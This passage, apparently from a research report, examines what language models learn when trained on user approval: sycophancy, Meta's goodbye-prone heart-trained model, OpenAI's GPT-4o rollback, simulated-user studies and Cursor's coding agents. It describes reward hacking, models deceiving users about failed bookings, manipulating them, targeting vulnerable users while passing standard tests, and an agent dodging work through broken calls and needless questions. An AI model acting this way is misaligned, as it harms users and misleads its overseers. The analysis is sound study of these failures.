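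Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the team also describes a version with a single λ for all prompts. This keeps average agreement constant, but agreement can still rise on prompts with a large reward gap and fall on others. The team has not trained a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

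The penalty depends on detecting whether an answer agrees with the user, which could be done with an AI judge, a small classifier or a measurement of the model's internal activity. The detector has to pick up implied agreement too, such as when an answer leaves out the evidence against the user's view. The company also has to know whether the user is wrong, because otherwise the penalty would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

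Training can make a model more sycophantic even with a fairly good detector. Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing answers in the example. The model starts with 32% of its answers agreeing openly, 8% agreeing in ways that the detector misses and 60% correcting the user. Open agreement and corrections now earn a reward of 0, but hidden agreement still earns 1. After one round, hidden agreement rises to 19% of all answers and total agreement to 47%. After three rounds with the same detector, hidden agreement reaches 64% and total agreement 76%, so the detector now misses most of the model's sycophancy.

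*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes the same weakness in a reward built from separately graded qualities. If the grader gives the more sycophantic of two answers a lower sycophancy score, even a large penalty for sycophancy can favour that answer.

That work is also relevant to whether replacing human raters with AI judges could avoid the problem, an approach Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports. An AI model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. One remedy is to refit the reward with a rule that undesirable qualities can never have a positive weight. The reward then can't favour anything the grader recognises as sycophancy, but it may still favour sycophancy the grader misses.

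## Chat models trained on users' approval

Companies rarely publish what happens when they train a chat model on its own users' reactions. Meta has reported an experiment with a control group. OpenAI has explained how a ChatGPT update went wrong but did not isolate the cause. Another group of researchers used simulated users to study what a chatbot learns when people reward harmful advice, because training one on real people for this purpose would be hard to justify.

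### Hearts at Meta

In their study of Meta AI, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chat model, all starting from Llama 3 70B. The reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 in all three, and the reward for safety 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

The predictions came from the team's reward model for hearts. Because hearts are so rare, the team first checked that they were predictable. In pairs of later messages, one with a heart and one without, the model scored the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

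It could also predict how users would react to a new model. For each of ten versions of the chat model that Meta had already tested on users, none of them trained on hearts, the team averaged the predicted chance of a heart over 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in Meta's A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

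Meta then randomly assigned users to the three new versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
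| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, at roughly 1,000 per million messages, so a 28% rise adds only about 280. The team's 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from 187 to 374. For the moderate version, the rise is 97 hearts per million, with an interval from 7 to 187. Both intervals treat every message as independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many messages, so the real uncertainty is larger and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

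The most visible change was in tone. Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. When a user said thank you, the baseline replied "No worries, take care!" and a heart-trained version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

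Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. The moderate version scored 0.07 below the baseline on the reward model, and the aggressive version scored 0.25 below. Under the formula for paired choices, expert annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues report the losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little, because adding the same number to every score would change them without changing which answers score higher.

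The team attributes the loss to a limited training budget, since training the model to earn hearts left less for training it to be helpful. Predicted hearts and helpfulness tended to rise together, so warmth itself probably did not make answers less useful.

Training on hearts conflicted more directly with safety. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes gave good refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions trained on hearts, and giving hearts more weight did not raise them further. Han and colleagues do not report whether the increase was statistically significant.

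### Why the model kept saying goodbye

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often use hearts to close a conversation. The reward model learned this association, and training then made goodbyes more common, as the covariance result predicts for any feature that correlates with high reward.

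One heart-trained version answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and asking fewer questions also tended to end conversations.

The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version used it in about 21,000 more messages per million than the baseline. If each of those messages were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, although other ways of saying goodbye may have contributed.

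Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight on hearts limited the problem. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn the reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

The warmer tone meets all three parts of the test for drift. The models behaved differently, the weight on hearts was the only thing that varied between them, and randomly assigned users gave the warmer versions more hearts. The goodbyes meet only the first two parts. Users had given hearts because they were leaving, which doesn't mean they wanted the chatbot to end the conversation for them. The experiment covers only one round of training, so it can't show whether the tone would keep getting warmer if Meta repeated the process.

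Han and colleagues measured tone, not agreement, so their study provides little evidence on whether the model repeated users' views back to them. Their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it offered no protection against a warm answer that confirmed a mistake. But a warm answer can still express disagreement, as the replies did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on advice.

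### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI, its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

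OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. A candidate known internally as HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

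Users' approval therefore affected the update twice, first through the thumbs ratings in the training reward and then through the user reactions that helped HH beat the other candidates. The second step resembles best-of-N selection, but with whole models instead of answers. It could have favoured a flattering candidate even if OpenAI had trained none of them on thumbs ratings.

OpenAI says that some of its expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style before the release, and that some said the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

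According to both accounts, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The testers' impressions conflicted with the good results from its other tests, and the company relied on the test results.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

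The version could do well in A/B tests and still meet with such a reaction because the tests measured averages, which can hide a minority who strongly dislike a model, and the public complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Flattery can also please a user at first and annoy her by the twentieth answer, and a thumbs-up on one answer doesn't measure that change.

### What caused the sycophancy

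OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it did not describe that signal. It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and said that each change, harmless or useful when tested alone, may have contributed once combined with the others.

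An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 points higher than an answer that agrees with the user's mistake. A new thumbs reward scores agreement 0.3 points higher, and so does another change to training. If OpenAI adds only one of them, corrections still lead by 0.2, so each looks safe by itself. With both, agreement leads by 0.1, and training starts to make the model more sycophantic.

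OpenAI could measure how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed by retraining the model with all the other changes and comparing it with the version it withdrew. It has not publicly reported such a comparison. The rollback doesn't show how much each change contributed, because it removed them all at once.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account than OpenAI did. They write that teams at the company examined HH and traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This may well be right, and it draws on what insiders said months after OpenAI's early assessment. However, the article doesn't describe how the teams reached that conclusion, so an outsider can't tell whether they ran an experiment or inferred it from the list of changes.

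The same article also contains evidence of other causes. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was itself sycophantic. It dated from late March, so a reward that first appeared in April can't explain its behaviour. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI returned to GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

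Thumbs ratings may still have played a part in March. OpenAI's second, fuller account describes the April reward as an addition, but its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a signal the company already used to teach its models. These accounts could both be true if the update added a reward based on ratings that OpenAI had previously used in another way.

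In that first statement, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible, but whether it helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. People came back to HH more often, so a count of daily visits would have supported the same release as the thumbs ratings.

The update meets the first part of the test for drift, because OpenAI described the model as noticeably more sycophantic, although it published no scores from before and after. It doesn't meet the second, because nobody has published evidence separating the effect of users' ratings on the model's weights from the effects of the other changes. It probably meets the third, because users in the A/B tests liked the new version and other experiments have found that people rate agreement highly.

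There is better evidence that users' approval caused the release. OpenAI said it launched the model because of positive signals from people who had tried it, so their reactions changed the answers that hundreds of millions of other people received, whatever effect the thumbs reward had during training.

### Sycophancy in OpenAI's later models

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good, a rule that would have applied to HH. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce small updates and their known limitations.

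OpenAI also changed how it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. It graded answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that could draw out sycophancy, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5's main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users than GPT-4o did.

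This is a large improvement, but the system card doesn't explain what a score of 0.052 means in practice. The A/B results are relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy was before or afterwards. If the same kind of grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, the tests would miss any sycophancy the grader fails to recognise. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 still took users' side much more often than people did.

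GPT-5 included a router, a component that decides which model answers each request. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. If users favoured a more agreeable model for a certain kind of question, the router could learn to send those questions to that model, even if the models themselves didn't change. OpenAI also listed measured correctness among the signals, which would discourage this when the agreeable answer is wrong.

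Commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Users can now choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", which moves some of the adjustment from training, which affects everyone, to a setting that affects one person.

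OpenAI's more recent safety reports focus on problems related to sycophancy. When it released an update in October 2025, the company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. It also created new evaluation sets for the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, hallucinations, alignment and deceptive behaviour towards users, but its sections on model safety and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it under another name. The GPT-5 figures appear to be the latest that allow a direct comparison between OpenAI's models, so it is unclear from published measurements whether sycophancy has kept falling.

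The newer reports also describe using feedback to find test cases, which carries less risk of rewarding flattery because someone can check the facts before deciding which answer was right. Both the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) list, under hallucinations, a test of the models' performance in cases that users flagged.

### Training on simulated approval

Meta and OpenAI both mixed users' approval with other rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when approval is the main or only goal and some users approve of things that harm them. Their main experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Each round had four steps:

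1. The chat model talked to simulated users, each with a different background and request.
2. Another AI model, instructed to take the user's perspective, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down.
4. Training made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.

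The team then started the next round with the updated model and continued until ratings stopped improving. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses separate good and bad examples rather than paired comparisons, so it would also work with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users.

The team built four settings and gave the simulated users a flaw in each.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
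|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice on whether to try something risky | Replies in a conversation where they had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
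| Political questions | Agreement with their politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well in these settings, apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. This speed is surprising because training has little to reinforce when a model almost never does something. A likely reason is that small changes could build up without the model first producing an extreme answer by chance. A reply that discouraged gambling slightly less than usual earned a slightly better rating, and the next round started from there.

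The same kind of training also made three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, much more harmful, including the largest, which has 27 billion weights. Training a model only to imitate the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

The political and therapy-style conversations come closest to the worry that a model will increasingly echo its users. In the booking conversations, by contrast, users wanted a table or a flight, and they approved of a false report because they couldn't see that the attempt had failed. Giving users a confirmation they could check would remove the reward for lying about bookings, but not the reward for telling users that gambling is a good idea when they want to hear it.

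### Singling out a small group

Many users in therapy-style conversations would rate honest advice above harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues mixed simulated users who rewarded encouragement with others who rewarded sound advice. The model could read notes about each user, which described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart from the notes, so it could earn the highest rating from each by giving them different answers.

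Training on only the top and bottom sixteenths of conversations, each about 6% of the total, may have increased the minority's influence. If all conversations were ranked together and the 2% gave especially high ratings, they could supply up to about a third of the positive examples. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be skewed similarly, since a few people rate often and most never do.

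The team also tested whether the model depended on being told that a user was gullible. In one test, the notes differed only in saying that the first kind of user liked red and the second kind liked blue. The model learned to behave harmfully towards users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original descriptions. In another test, nothing in the opening text distinguished the two kinds, so the model had to rely on how the user replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of conversations with users who didn't.

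Paid raters don't usually create this risk. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases annotators in general. A user's ratings are linked to her conversation, and often to a memory profile. Training on these together could teach a model which people welcome which kinds of answer. The model would store this in its weights and could apply it to new users who resemble them.

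Targeting also makes the harm harder to find. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study and on a standard test for toxic language. Even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers, the scores often barely changed. When 2% of simulated users had, the therapy-trained model's scores were indistinguishable from those before training. Standard tests don't include users with the traits that trigger the behaviour, so a model can pass them and still give harmful answers to the people most at risk.

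When the team asked a trained model to think before it answered, the model nearly always justified the harmful reply in its written reasoning as good for the user, even though its training had not included such reasoning. Someone checking the reasoning for bad intentions would have found mostly expressions of concern. The team cautions that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

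Small groups can also influence a model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis*, a study of models trained on user feedback, found that a single ordinary user's ratings could plant false information that the model then gave to everyone. Pooling feedback from many users therefore doesn't fully protect a model, and companies have reason to check ratings for unusual patterns before training on them.

### Two countermeasures

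Williams and colleagues first tried to counteract the harmful ratings with ordinary safety training. In every round, they mixed in examples of helpful and harmless answers from two public datasets. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

The countermeasure did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. The safety examples probably resembled the test questions more than they resembled a conversation with a user who wants permission to gamble. A company that relied on the scores would have concluded that the countermeasure worked, and might have released a model that was as harmful as before to users who rewarded harm.

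The second countermeasure used another model, GPT-4o mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. The team tried giving the model a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These methods often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

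Filtering backfired in the booking conversations. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, because the filter could catch such false claims, and learned to make users doubt their plans instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users who gave up on the trip had no failed booking to complain about. This manipulation is worse than the false claims in one respect, because a traveller will eventually discover that she has no ticket but may never realise that the chatbot talked her out of buying one.

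In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful answers, but the model still became harmful. The borderline conversations that the filter let through were enough to teach it the general direction. Filtering out unacceptable answers one by one does not stop the model from learning what the remaining answers have in common. If users consistently prefer the least cautious of the acceptable answers, the model still learns to be less cautious.

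The results don't show whether a much better filter would succeed. GPT-4o mini was small even by 2024 standards, and it had particular trouble recognising subtle harm in the booking and advice conversations. Current models would probably catch more, but they would also be judging the output of more capable chat models, which might learn subtler ways to earn approval.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

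An obvious objection to these experiments is that the team designed its simulated users to have these flaws. If a user rewards encouragement to steal, a model trained on that user's ratings will unsurprisingly learn to encourage theft. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience.

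They reply that the argument holds even if there are only a few such people. Real feedback can be misleading, they say, because some people want validation, some rate an answer before its consequences appear, and users often can't see what the chatbot has done. They argue that it doesn't matter if most people give sensible ratings, since a model could single out 2% of users and the effect showed little sign of weakening in smaller groups. They describe the experiments as showing what can happen, not how often it does.

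Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on feedback made models better at convincing real annotators that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because the model has more information about them. They didn't experiment on real users because repeatedly releasing and retraining a model would be expensive, and deliberately exposing people to this kind of advice would be hard to defend.

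This answers the objection that such users don't exist, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues' analysis of thumbs ratings of Claude conversations supports that answer. But it doesn't establish whether the effect would occur in a real product. The simulated users rated every conversation by a consistent standard, whereas real users rate very few answers, often for unrelated reasons. Vulnerable users might not rate often enough for a model to learn what distinguishes them.

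Companies also combine users' ratings with rewards for safety and accuracy throughout training. Unlike safety examples on other subjects, a safety reward can score the same answers that vulnerable users like. Han and colleagues used separate prompts for each reward, so their experiment doesn't show how well this would work either. A more realistic test would keep the simulated 2%, make their ratings as rare and noisy as hearts, and add a safety reward for the same conversations.

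Within the simulation, the therapy-style and political results meet every part of the test for drift. The same model behaved differently after training, the simulated ratings caused the change, and the team had specified in advance what the users would reward. The targeted result is especially strong evidence that the ratings were the cause, because one model learned to behave in opposite ways towards two groups that approved of different things. The booking result also followed the ratings, but it went against what those users were trying to achieve. The simulation does not measure how often real users' ratings have the same effect.

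## Coding tools trained on which suggestions users keep

Some companies that make coding tools record how users respond to suggestions, retrain the model on those responses, release the new version and repeat the process. Williams and colleagues did the same with simulated users. The feedback is mostly implicit. Programmers rarely rate a suggestion, but they accept it or keep typing, and later they keep, change or delete the code they accepted.

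The makers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, have described two of the fastest of these loops. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build in December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Cursor's accounts of its training predate the sale and use the old name.

### Learning when to show nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It can show a suggestion whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and she accepts it by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has many acceptances and rejections to train on.

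Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simple reward. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If a model receives a reward of 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 for showing nothing, its expected reward for making a suggestion is p − 0.25, where p is the chance of acceptance. The model therefore does better by showing nothing when p is below 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. More generally, a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection puts the threshold at t. Users' choices determine p, but the company sets the threshold by deciding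 how heavily to penalise unwanted suggestions.

This simple reward would be the same for a closing bracket as for a whole function. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on the model's ability to jump to other places in the code.

The training method, called a policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction

E[r × ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action (which can be showing nothing), π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and r is the reward. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

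The average, E, has to cover actions from the current model. Once training has changed the weights, the existing records describe an older model. If the old model made a certain suggestion half the time and the new one makes it 5% of the time, the old records would give that suggestion ten times the influence it should have. They would also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model makes. Cursor therefore releases each version to users and collects new responses before the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

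The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected. This is a useful drift towards users' preferences, although Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they compared the two models in an A/B test.

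### How GitHub uses acceptance

GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, also suggests edits as people type, but its developers rely less directly on whether users accept them. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025), GitHub says it first trained a model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests show the final edit but not the steps that led to it, and they contain almost no examples of moments when the right action was to leave the code alone.

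GitHub then recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company and trained a model to imitate their edits. It also trained later versions with reinforcement learning, using a large reasoning model to grade the suggestions. GitHub used users' reactions at the end, in A/B tests that helped decide which version to release.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
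|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The last column multiplies the other two. It assumes that the changes are relative and that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept. On those assumptions, Copilot's May and November releases look much like Cursor's. The acceptance rate rose by about a quarter, but users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, or slightly fewer. An acceptance rate alone can't show whether a tool has become better at writing code or only better at withholding suggestions that users would reject.

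*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the current training. Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams found that acceptances and rejections were useful signals but did not reliably identify good training examples. They used acceptance to calibrate the AI grader instead of rewarding it directly. The grader judged suggestions that users had accepted or dismissed, and an AI agent studied its right and wrong judgements and rewrote its instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer on the examples used for calibration. Users' choices therefore affect the model's weights only through the grader's instructions.

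One of their experiments shows a risk of using dismissals as a reward. The editor sometimes showed a suggestion again in a different form after the user had ignored it. Stopping this reduced dismissals by 22.4% with the same model. A reward based directly on dismissals would have penalised the model for a fault in the interface.

### Retraining an agent every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and makes changes at a user's request. Most of its training takes place before release. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training in predicting text, to build coding knowledge, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mainly uses simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer much more accurately than a user.

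*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the real-time reinforcement learning that Cursor added to learn from real people. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. As with Tab, the short cycle keeps the data close to the current model's behaviour. Users' responses are still a noisy signal, and each update needs a large batch of them.

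In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report starting rates or margins of error. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased some users regardless of what it wrote.

### Broken commands and needless questions

Twice, Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

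The first case involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. If Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task, and success scores 1 and failure −1, a genuine attempt scores −0.6 on average. An invalid call ends the attempt and removes the example from the data, so it receives no penalty. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely but doesn't discourage invalid calls, which become increasingly likely as a result.

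Training can produce broken calls without any intention on the model's part, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Some calls break by chance, and on hard tasks these escape the penalty that everything else receives. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the training data and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would now earn −1, so trying the task would again be the better choice.

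The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so asking the user a question was safer than making a risky edit. Some of these questions were useful, since an agent should ask about ambiguous requests. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

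A reward of zero for doing nothing works well in Tab, because a programmer who is typing may not want a suggestion. Composer's user has asked for a change, so avoiding the work fails the user, and the reward didn't account for that. Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code, noticed the decline, and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. It hasn't published the new formula. Any such fix has to penalise unnecessary questions without discouraging necessary ones.

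### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation contradicts it. Real users object when their software doesn't work. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, so each hack reveals a flaw in the reward.

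In both of Cursor's cases, the reward failed to capture what users wanted, and their feedback did not automatically correct the problem. Users were probably annoyed when a task ended in a broken command, but Cursor had discarded those examples. They could also complain about needless questions, but the reward formula kept encouraging them until staff changed it.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a similar experience. Two candidate models passed the automated tests and showed no clear harm in A/B tests with real users, but further testing found that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put new lines in the wrong place. A tester could see these faults on the screen, but averages over many users had hidden them.

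The same teams also found a reward hack without live users. They had added a bonus for responses containing several edits, and some models learned to earn it with pointless additions such as trivial comments. Models trained with the bonus made slightly more edits per response, but an AI judge predicted that users would accept a smaller share of them (a median of 30.7%, compared with 34.4% without the bonus). The two groups of nine models differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does show that a simulated score can be checked against other measures.

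Cursor's argument holds best for failures that users notice quickly and that the company records. It is much weaker for failures users can't see, such as a security flaw in code that runs correctly. The simulated travellers in Williams and colleagues' study likewise approved of false booking confirmations. Once somebody has found a hack, fast retraining can get a repair to users the same day, but it can get a new hack to them just as fast.

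### Training on the user's corrections

Acceptance is a yes or a no, whereas an edit also shows what the user wanted instead. CIPHER used edits to write a description of the user's preferences and left the weights alone. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied how to change the weights with logs that contain a request, the model's draft and the user's edited version. They identify three ways to use such a record. If a user changes "passionate about" to "interested in", a company can:

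- train the model to imitate her version;
- train it to prefer her version to the draft;
- treat the amount of editing as a cost and train the model to reduce it.

Imitating users' edits works well only if users fully correct the drafts. In the team's theory, each edit has a probability of at least γ of producing the best possible answer, so editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the gap between the drafts and the best answers. If γ is 0.9, at most 10% of the gap remains, but if it is 0.1, up to 90% may remain, and a model that imitates the edits will have the same gap. Learning a preference between the two versions avoids this problem because an incomplete edit is still better than the draft. However, this method requires logs that cover the kinds of answer the trained model will give.

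The team tested the first two methods on summaries and emails, using an AI model in place of the user. During training, the model acted as either a thorough editor, which applied all its preferences to each draft, or a partial editor, which applied only some. All testing after training used the thorough editor. The table gives the average amount of editing per word or punctuation mark in the draft, so lower is better.

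| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer it to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation helped much less when the summaries in the logs were only partly edited. Combining the methods worked far better for summaries, but it did worse than either method alone on emails that were only partly edited. The experiment used no real logs or code, so it doesn't show how completely real people edit.

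*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the edits of programmers using CodeBuddy, a coding tool from the Chinese company Tencent. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks what fills the gap between them, whether the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it or ignores it and types her own code. Once she moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, Echo treats the code in the gap as the right answer.

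Another AI model cuts this down to the part she needed when the suggestion appeared, short enough to check in seconds. Further filters remove invalid code, exposed passwords and other bad practices that the model might copy. Echo also needs examples where it should suggest nothing, but only about one for every ten others in a set of 50,000. With more of them, the model made suggestions too rarely.

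Over five months, Echo's acceptance rate among Tencent's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A tool can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less, as the results from Cursor and Copilot show, although Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as a measure that can't be gamed. Suggesting less probably doesn't explain Echo's improvement, because the share of all code that the tool wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. However, the team kept revising its methods during the five months and doesn't report a randomised comparison, so the whole ten-point rise can't be credited to learning from edits.

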